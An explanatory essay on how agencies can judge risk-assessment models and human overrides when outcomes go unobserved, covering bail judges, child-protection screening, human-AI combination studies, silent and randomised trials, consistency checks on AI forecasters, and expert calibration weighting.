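When an agency can't check a model's predictions against outcomes, it often has a person check them instead. Judges see a bail score but decide for themselves, and child protection call screeners can depart from a family's risk score. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that all ten documents it examined on controversial US risk-assessment algorithms emphasised human discretion. Allegheny County, for example, expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its screening tool because screeners were willing to use their own judgement.

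### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer often has information that the model lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two practical reasons for allowing overrides: errors in the data, and unusual facts about a case, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg. Most examples are less dramatic. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that a standard risk score for patients with bleeding in the gut leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse. A doctor can ask the patient whether they take these drugs.

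The reviewer also has to know when such information justifies an override. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of the overridden predictions were wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, its right predictions outnumber its wrong ones four to one, so the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. This threshold rises with the model's accuracy, reaching 19 times for a model that is right 95% of the time.

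People would normally learn when to override a prediction by finding out which of their past overrides were right. Call screeners and bail judges often get no such feedback, so they could override predictions for twenty years without getting better at it.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on many tasks where the right answer is known. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which used older types of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, so 0.5 is half the usual spread between results.

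| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 review came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

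In the 2024 review, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 on tasks where the AI was more accurate. One research team had found both patterns using the same experimental design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
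| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, human review will help least where experts predict worse than a model, as they often do when feedback is sparse.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found a similar loss when they combined human and AI forecasts of events that had not yet happened. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees compared 30 technology ventures raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predicted which would raise more. The correlation with the actual ranking was 0.74 for the best model, 0.45 for the best investor and 0.67 for their combined rankings. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human's final check makes a clearly superior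 machine less accurate. However, they combined finished rankings, so the investor could not look at the model's reasoning and correct particular mistakes.

Averaging a model's forecast with a less accurate expert's can improve accuracy. Suppose the model's mean squared error is M and the expert's is E, and their errors are uncorrelated and each average zero. The simple average of their forecasts then has a mean squared error of (M + E)/4, which is smaller than M if E is less than 3M. But an organisation needs outcomes to estimate M and E, so without them it can't tell whether including the expert's forecast would help.

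### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern US between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant based on facts such as age and previous arrests. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

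A lenient judge will see more missed hearings and new arrests than a strict one, however well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed hearings or been arrested again if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, as in the New York studies, to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released.

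By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the other judges, so a court could not have identified them by seniority. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine*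 (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that 62 judges is a small sample, so the evidence on why some did better is only suggestive.

The researchers could identify the better judges only because they had many outcomes and cases were assigned to judges almost at random. When they ignored the random assignment and made no assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

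Judges elsewhere may have more to add. The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything during it.

A judge may also have good reason to reject a recommendation without disputing the prediction behind it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, and found signs that the system's recommendations were harsher than necessary. A judge could be right to release more people than such a system recommends, even if the system ranks their risks correctly, but a comparison at equal release rates can't detect this benefit.

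### Call screeners and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County showed how reviewers respond when a score is wrong. After the county introduced its risk tool in August 2016, the software sometimes read nonzero values in a family's data as zero and so displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Most were equal or close, but some differed a great deal.

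The tool marked the highest-scoring reports for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Screeners investigated 66% of all marked reports, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigation, more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.

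De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still listen to the call and find the correct information in the family's records. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

These findings are more encouraging than those on bail, but they concern a different ability. The screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores better than the displayed ones, which shows that the screeners could often tell when a score was faulty, but not that they could predict harm to a child better than a correct score could. The decision to provide services is only a partial check, because it is another official judgement and is made only for families whom screeners chose to investigate.

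Spotting a faulty score requires much less feedback than improving on a correctly calculated one. A screener can open a family's file and find five previous reports that seem to have been left out of the score. But she can only know that a correctly calculated score is too low for this family if she has learned how similar families fared.

### Testing whether experts add information

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still know something useful that the model does not. Alur and colleagues designed a test for such knowledge and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The standard score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and blood test results. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions to admit patients or send them home were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would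 also have caught 98% of the patients who needed urgent treatment or had another bad outcome, compared with the 99% that the doctors caught.

The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts and compares the doctors' errors with those that would result from swapping their decisions within each pair. If the doctors had no useful information beyond those facts, their decisions would be statistically independent of the outcomes, given the facts, and swapping would remove errors about as often as it added them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in two. It would have made no difference in the other pairs, because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same.

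A split of 42 to 2 would almost never occur by chance. The doctors admitted too many patients overall, but they had information that no algorithm limited to these nine facts could have used. Based on an accuracy comparison alone, the hospital might have stopped using that information.

The test requires an outcome for every patient, whatever the doctor decided. That was roughly possible here because other specialists usually chose the treatment, and the hospitals could see whether patients who were sent home came back. The test would not work for bail, because whenever the decisions in a pair differed, one defendant would be in jail, and no one could observe what that defendant would have done if released.

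The test could wrongly credit doctors with insight when they predict who will recover after cardiac arrest. Suppose two comatose patients have identical files, and the doctor expects one to die and withdraws that patient's life support. That patient dies and the other recovers. Swapping the two predictions would add errors, so the doctor would seem to have insight even if the choice between the patients was arbitrary. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome.

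### Automation bias and double counting

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available information that it is wrong. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on a mistaken alert. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that complex tasks and time pressure make the bias worse, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

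Even a reviewer who avoids both extremes may combine the evidence badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, and a shadow on the scan raises it to 50%. The AI then flags the scan because of the same shadow. A radiologist who counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength will raise the estimate to 90%, even though both judgements rest on the same shadow. In a field with good feedback, patients' later results would show that these estimates were too high. Without feedback, the AI's agreement would only make the radiologist more confident.

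### Loss of skill

Reviewers may lose the skill they need to review predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in just one study. That study followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

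The study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. But the clinics could measure the drop by counting how often doctors found growths. If call screeners became worse at recognising danger, their agency would have no such figure. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who have never worked without a tool will catch its errors as well as their predecessors did.

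### Trust when nobody sees the results

An AI system can reduce the burden on reviewers by giving advice only when it is likely to help. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system when they never learn whether its advice was right. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision, but gave the others no advice on two of the first six. The researchers then measured how often participants changed their answers to follow the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

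| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves expert | 38% | 53% |
| Did not | 73% | 68% |

Abstaining made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to accept advice, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with. The others became slightly less willing, but this could be due to chance.

Accepting the advice was reasonable in this experiment because it was always sound. But the researchers had picked the two abstentions at random, while telling participants that the AI advised when its input would be beneficial. The experts' greater willingness to follow the advice therefore did not come from better advice. A system that abstained arbitrarily could gain experts' trust in the same way, and without feedback they would not discover that its abstentions were arbitrary.

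Patients and clients, who rely on the expert's final recommendation, have even less evidence to judge it by. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a simulated adviser. Some advisers made a mistake, which they or an AI then corrected, so everyone got a valid timetable. Participants trusted advisers less after a mistake, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 166 people who watched a simulated ultrasound scan. These participants also rated the technician as more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or had to ask the AI for help.

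People in these experiments lowered their trust because they saw a mistake. If a doctor wrongly predicts that a patient will never wake and withdraws life support, the family does not see the mistake. Having an AI monitor may also make the doctor seem more expert, even if the monitor cannot detect such errors.

### Three ways to divide the work

An organisation can let a person decide after seeing the model's advice, have the model pass doubtful cases to a person, or ask people only for information that a fixed rule then combines. These arrangements differ in how much the organisation must learn from outcomes.

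| Who does what | What the organisation must learn from outcomes |
|---|---|
| A person decides, with advice | Whether each reviewer's overrides improve on the model |
| The model passes on doubtful cases | How accurate the model and the staff each are on those cases |
| People supply information, and a rule combines it | Whether each item raises or lowers the risk, and ideally by how much |

Letting a person make the final decision takes the most outcome data to evaluate, because reviewers differ. In a study of bail decisions, an average across all the judges would have hidden the few whose overrides helped. The study had nearly 38,000 cases but only about 600 per judge, and the researchers still had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

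Passing doubtful cases to a person, which researchers call deferral, makes sense if people do better than the model on those cases, but the cases may be just as hard for people. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the 200 cases it marks as doubtful, and staff would be right on 60%. Passing these cases to staff would add 20 mistakes. Deferral also doesn't correct the model's errors in cases where it is confident. Rambachan's finding that some judges could leave extreme bail cases to an algorithm gives deferral some support, but the finding relied on outcomes from lenient judges.

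Asking people only for information requires the least outcome data. A social worker could rate the condition of a home on a fixed scale and record whether anyone had spoken to the child alone, and a rule could add these items to the facts on file. If the rule weights all items equally, the agency only has to know whether each one raises or lowers the risk. It can check whether the ratings are consistent without any outcome data, by having two social workers rate the same home. Goldfarb and colleagues did something similar for AI answers about the news, turning experts' reasoning into written rating scales and revising any scale on which the raters kept disagreeing. But agreement between raters doesn't show whether a rating predicts what happens to the child.

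An organisation can make better use of what people know when it has more outcome data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose using an expert's judgement to separate cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish. They found that this can improve predictions for some groups of cases, even where the algorithm is more accurate than the expert on average, and that those groups can be identified in advance.

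There is still only limited evidence that dividing the work between people and AI improves results. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was too small to rule out chance. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

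A fixed rule also needs protection against faulty data and exceptional cases. Staff should be able to correct a wrong entry and have the software recalculate the score, which they can do without knowing any outcomes. Someone should also have the authority to set the score aside because of a fact that the forms don't cover, such as a broken leg. The agency can limit this power to specific facts that a colleague can verify, and record each use so that someone can check the decision if the outcome ever becomes known.

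## What evidence can justify reliance before outcomes arrive?

An agency that records every override of its risk model may wait ten years to learn which overrides were right, but it must decide now whether to use the model. In the meantime, it can create some of the missing outcomes or look for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

### Buying outcomes

A court could release some defendants at random to find out how the people it jails would behave if released. Suppose judges want to jail 4,000 of 10,000 defendants, and the court releases 200 of the 4,000 by lottery. If 60 of the 200 fail to appear, the rate for all 4,000 would probably be between 24% and 36%. This estimate requires no assumption about how judges decide whom to jail, because the court chose the 200 at random. The court could also use the 200 outcomes to test any algorithm on people whom judges would have jailed.

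The lottery would lead to 60 missed hearings and perhaps some new crimes. The victim of such a crime could fairly complain that a judge had wanted the offender in jail. The court could exclude defendants charged with violence, but it would then learn nothing about them. The lottery would at least never jail anyone at random, because the missing outcomes are those of release.

Other agencies can't use lotteries as freely. A child protection agency can't leave a random sample of children in homes that its staff believe to be dangerous. Medical ethicists generally accept random allocation only when experts are unsure which option is better. This standard allows a lottery among borderline cases but not where all the experts agree, even though a shared mistake could go unnoticed longest there.

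A court ruling once produced this kind of evidence by accident. In 1966 the US Supreme Court decided in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had unlawfully kept a prisoner in a secure psychiatric hospital after his sentence ended. The state then moved almost 1,000 patients held in similar circumstances to ordinary mental hospitals, although psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous. Over the next four years, fewer than 3% had to return to a secure hospital. Many were no longer young, and the ordinary hospitals still supervised them at first, so the psychiatrists' predictions might have been more accurate for other people. But the psychiatrists could not have discovered this mistake while the patients stayed in secure hospitals.

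Sometimes the outcome exists and an organisation only has to find it, as when a hospital traces patients who went elsewhere. Mansouri values tracing a case by multiplying the width of the range in which its probability could lie by how much the model's error depends on the answer, then dividing by the cost. Suppose patient A's chance of a missed heart attack could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and patient B's from 1% to 3%. If the model's error depends equally on both answers and tracing costs the same, tracing A is 15 times as useful. If tracing A costs $300 and tracing B costs $10, the hospital should start with B.

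### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current cases but staff don't see them, so the predictions can't affect the outcomes. *The silent trial* (2022), by Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, describes such a trial of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants' ultrasound scans. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers dealt with these changes, the AUC rose to at least 0.85.

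A silent trial can reveal some faults without outcome data. In Allegheny County, software displayed wrong risk scores because it read some family data as zero. Staff could have found this fault before launch by recalculating a sample of the scores by hand.

The outcomes in a silent trial depend on what staff do, so a model that predicts death whenever doctors withdraw life support will look accurate. A silent trial also can't show how staff would respond to the predictions, because they don't see them. A sepsis model might correctly flag 100 patients whom nurses were already treating, and its alerts might not have changed those patients' care.

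### Randomised trials

A randomised trial compares outcomes for people with and without the tool. This avoids the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, because any extra deaths the tool causes will show up in the group with the tool.

MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested AI in breast cancer screening on almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk, sent most mammograms to a single radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers then counted the cancers diagnosed before the next screening, many of which the first screening had missed. The final results appeared in January 2026.

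| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The difference in how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial mainly aimed to show that screening with AI was not much worse, and it did. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone, and the trial has not shown that AI reduces deaths. The trial also took almost five years, so a hospital buying a newer version of the system has to assume that the results still apply.

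A trial tests the tool together with the people who use it. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used data to decide which students needed help. The graduation rate rose by seven percentage points, and some of the credit must go to the advisers. In another trial, employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, so even perfect recommendations would have achieved little.

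Trials must be very large to detect changes in rare outcomes. If a tool reduced child deaths from ten to eight per 10,000 referrals, a trial would need about 350,000 referrals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial of risk scores could get a result from 4,752 child referrals because it counted later reports of maltreatment, which are far more common than deaths.

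Comparing the years before and after a tool's introduction is easier but less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 67% after New Jersey began using a risk tool widely, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of other reforms to prosecution.

Developers sometimes offer explanations of a model's predictions as a reason to trust it. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that trust should rest on accuracy tests and on studies of how the model affects decisions. Doctors may mistake an explanation for an account of what causes the illness. They may then trust or reject a model based on whether its explanation fits their beliefs, regardless of how good the model is.

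### Do the forecasts agree with each other?

If an AI forecaster gives a 20% chance that a certain war will start by 2030 and a 15% chance that it will start by 2035, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. A war that starts by 2030 has also started by 2035, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Readers can detect this error as soon as they see the two forecasts.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. The tester asks several questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way.

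| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Opposites | The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't add up to 100% |
| Rewording | Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability |
| Implication | If A can't happen without B, A is no more likely than B |
| Conditions | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both |

GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, broke the rule on opposites by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of tests. On a rule about conditional probabilities, it had large violations in 59% of tests. The researchers also asked an older model, GPT-3.5, to decide bail for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the defendant's criminal record had been worse. Researchers can identify this fault without knowing how the defendants would have behaved.

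Even a very strong system can fail these checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on positions it should have rated equally, such as a board and its mirror image. In rare cases, its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by as much as 69%. A failed check proves that a model made a particular mistake, but not that it performs poorly overall. A model that passes may still have rare faults that the testers missed.

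*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the size of an inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In the war example, a bettor buys one ticket for 15 cents that pays $1 if war starts by 2035, and sells another for 20 cents that pays $1 if war starts by 2030. The bettor keeps the 5-cent difference whatever happens. If war starts by 2030, the two payouts cancel out. If it starts after 2030 but by 2035, the bettor also wins $1.

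Removing an inconsistency may improve the forecasts very little. The closest consistent pair, 17.5% for both dates, always gets a better average Brier score than the original pair, but the improvement is only 0.0006 if war starts by 2030 or has not started by 2035. If the real chance of war is 60%, the corrected forecasts are almost as bad as the original ones.

### How well consistency tracks accuracy

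Consistent models tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' consistency with their Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation for all checks combined was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Checks on conditional probabilities were the most informative, at 0.69 to 0.92. Some other checks were useless. For example, on questions written from news articles, models whose forecasts for opposite outcomes were more consistent were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

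Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by consistency and by accuracy in predicting share prices, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But large differences in consistency went with small differences in accuracy. A bettor exploiting the inconsistencies could make about 100 times as much profit from the least consistent model as from the most consistent one, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

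Results also depend on how the tester asks. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handled related questions from prediction markets consistently.

The correlation could disappear if developers train models to pass the checks. A program that always answers 50% passes several of them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies. It did better on the checks they had targeted but was not reliably more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of revising forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system that searched the news.

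| Method of revision | Change in Brier score (a fall is better) | Change in violations of the implication rule |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to reconcile forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −83% |
| Averaging ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one also made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some inconsistencies. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from this method, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from re-examining the evidence.

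All these comparisons used questions with early answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions drawn from past news. Its forecasts for events up to 2028 became 44% more consistent on one measure and 19% more consistent on another. No one can check whether they also became more accurate until the events are over.

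A forecaster's predictions can all be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Fluri and colleagues add that their consistency checks do not suit predictions that affect the outcome. A hospital model that leads doctors to withdraw life support by predicting death can be as consistent as one that leads them to continue it by predicting recovery.

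### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Another approach is to score forecasters on related questions whose answers can be checked. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains a method that Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. A panel of experts answers the question that matters and a set of "seed questions" from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and a middle estimate they think is as likely to be too high as too low.

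An expert who answers ten seed questions should expect about one true figure to fall outside the ranges. The chance of three or more falling outside through bad luck alone is 7%, and the chance of five or more is only 0.2%. Cooke's accuracy score is a probability of this kind that also takes account of the expert's middle estimates. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because a wide one, such as 3% to 90% of a population infected with a disease, gives little information. The organisers multiply the two scores, drop experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and weight the rest by the product.

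| Expert | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 83% |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 17% |
| C | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | None |

In this invented panel, expert C gives the narrowest ranges and might make the strongest impression in a meeting, but has no influence on the result.

Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, which is a good reason not to rely on credentials alone. Weighted panels were more accurate and more informative than panels that counted every expert equally. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an earlier comparison of this kind judged the weighting method by its own scoring formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test would set the weights with some of the questions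 and score the panel on the rest.

The method's longest test has been on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995 and killed 19 people in 1997. Scientists have since used the method to estimate the chance of explosions and other dangers there, usually over the next year. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% were better than an uninformed baseline. The volcano had killed nobody else by 2014, although fast avalanches of hot gas and rock, called pyroclastic flows, had come closer to populated areas. This is a useful record for a field with few eruptions, but an uninformed baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether weighting the experts equally would have done as well.

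Seed questions can also provide less information than their number suggests when their answers are related. Suppose ten of them ask about inflation in ten European countries, and an energy crisis pushes all ten figures up. A good expert who didn't foresee the crisis could miss every one. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which tests that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were closely related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

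### Does Cooke's method suit AI forecasters?

AI systems can answer thousands of seed questions, while human experts may tire after a few dozen. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried a version of the method on panels of language models answering exam questions. In a mixed panel of seven models, weighting raised accuracy on the harder exam from 84% to 88%. The best single model matched that, so weighting mainly protected the panel against its weaker members. The gain was smaller for a panel of three strong models.

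Forecasting ability is harder to test, because an AI may have read the answer to a seed question or may find it online. The organisers therefore need questions that nobody can answer yet, in practice questions about the next few months. A minister who wants a forecast for 2050 would have to assume that the AI systems that best predict those months are also the best at predicting 25 years ahead.

This assumption is more reasonable for some subjects than others. Colson and Cooke consider the toxicity of a new substance in humans ideal, because experts can reason from related measurements, such as its effects on animals. They warn that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. On that view, seed questions could help choose between forecasts of how fast an ice sheet will melt, but would be much less useful for forecasts of which governments will fall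 in the 2040s.

Giving some experts more weight than others can't correct a mistake the whole panel shares. Seed questions can't reveal it either where nobody knows the answers, as with the cardiac-arrest patients whom specialists considered nearly hopeless.

### What does a tool have to beat?

Even good evidence about a tool doesn't settle whether to use it, because people disagree about what to compare it with. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan set a demanding standard in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), concluding that developers should have to show that a predictive system is not harmful before anyone uses it. They examined eight systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and to make decisions about them. Wang and her colleagues argue that such systems are not as accurate, fair or efficient as developers promise, because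 of flaws that redesign can't easily remove. For instance, a prediction that a student will drop out does not show what would help, and the outcome in the data is often a poor substitute for the one that matters.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the New York bail simulation, in effect reply that someone has to make the decision. If a court rejects an algorithm because it makes mistakes, judges will go on deciding, and they make mistakes too. Many of the objections to algorithms apply equally to people, so they are no reason to prefer an official's judgement. Like algorithms, judges have learned only from the defendants they released, and social workers rely on signs that may not reflect real danger.

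This argument is strong for bail decisions, where researchers have measured judges' errors. It is weaker where nobody has measured the errors of either the people or the model, as in much of child protection. Knowing that social workers make mistakes doesn't tell us whether a model makes fewer. A model can also repeat the same mistake across a whole county, while 50 social workers will make different ones.

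Comparing a tool only with an unaided official may also be too narrow. A tool that beats call screeners might still do no better than a ten-item checklist that costs almost nothing. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, cite research showing that public agencies without a predictive model often use simple priority rules, such as putting people with ties to the area first for housing vouchers. Agencies may also be able to help more people instead of predicting who needs help most.

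Both sides could accept a trial that included the checklist. Until someone runs one, the burden of proof matters most, and it should depend on what happens if the prediction is wrong.

### Reversible and irreversible mistakes

Suppose 100 patients in a coma have identical files, and a model estimates that each has a 1% chance of recovery. The hospital has always withdrawn life support from such patients, so its records can't rule out a true chance of 5%. The hospital could withdraw life support now, or continue it for a week and then withdraw it from patients who have not improved. Suppose four in five of the patients who could recover would show some improvement within that week.

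| | If 1 in 100 could recover | If 5 in 100 could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries lost by withdrawing now | 1 | 5 |
| Recoveries lost by waiting a week | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weeks of intensive care per extra recovery | 125 | 25 |

The model's accuracy affects the decision only if the hospital's limit is between 25 and 125 weeks of intensive care for one more recovery. If the hospital is willing to provide 200 weeks, it should wait whichever figure is right, and if it has so few beds that it can provide only 20, it should not wait in either case.

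Waiting also lets the hospital collect the missing outcomes, and it can still withdraw life support next week. After 300 such patients, the hospital would expect about two to have improved and recovered if the model is right, and about 12 if the real chance is 5%.

The table leaves out some harms of waiting. A patient may survive with brain damage so severe that the family would have preferred to let them die. By then the patient may be breathing unaided, with no life support left to withdraw. So waiting is not fully reversible either, and the family's view of such a life should count as much as the number of beds.

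Favouring the more reversible option doesn't help when both options could be irreversible. An officer who sees signs of a nuclear attack could start a war by responding to a false alarm, but could lose the chance to respond by waiting if the attack is real. Governments can reduce this dilemma in advance by ensuring that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike, so that nobody has to act on an unconfirmed warning.

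People also have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. If an agency uses an untested risk score to offer families a weekly visit, a family that doesn't need the visits can say so, and the agency can stop visiting. A judge can also return a child from foster care, but if the child would have been safe at home, nothing in the file will show it, and the agency may never have a reason to ask for the child's return.
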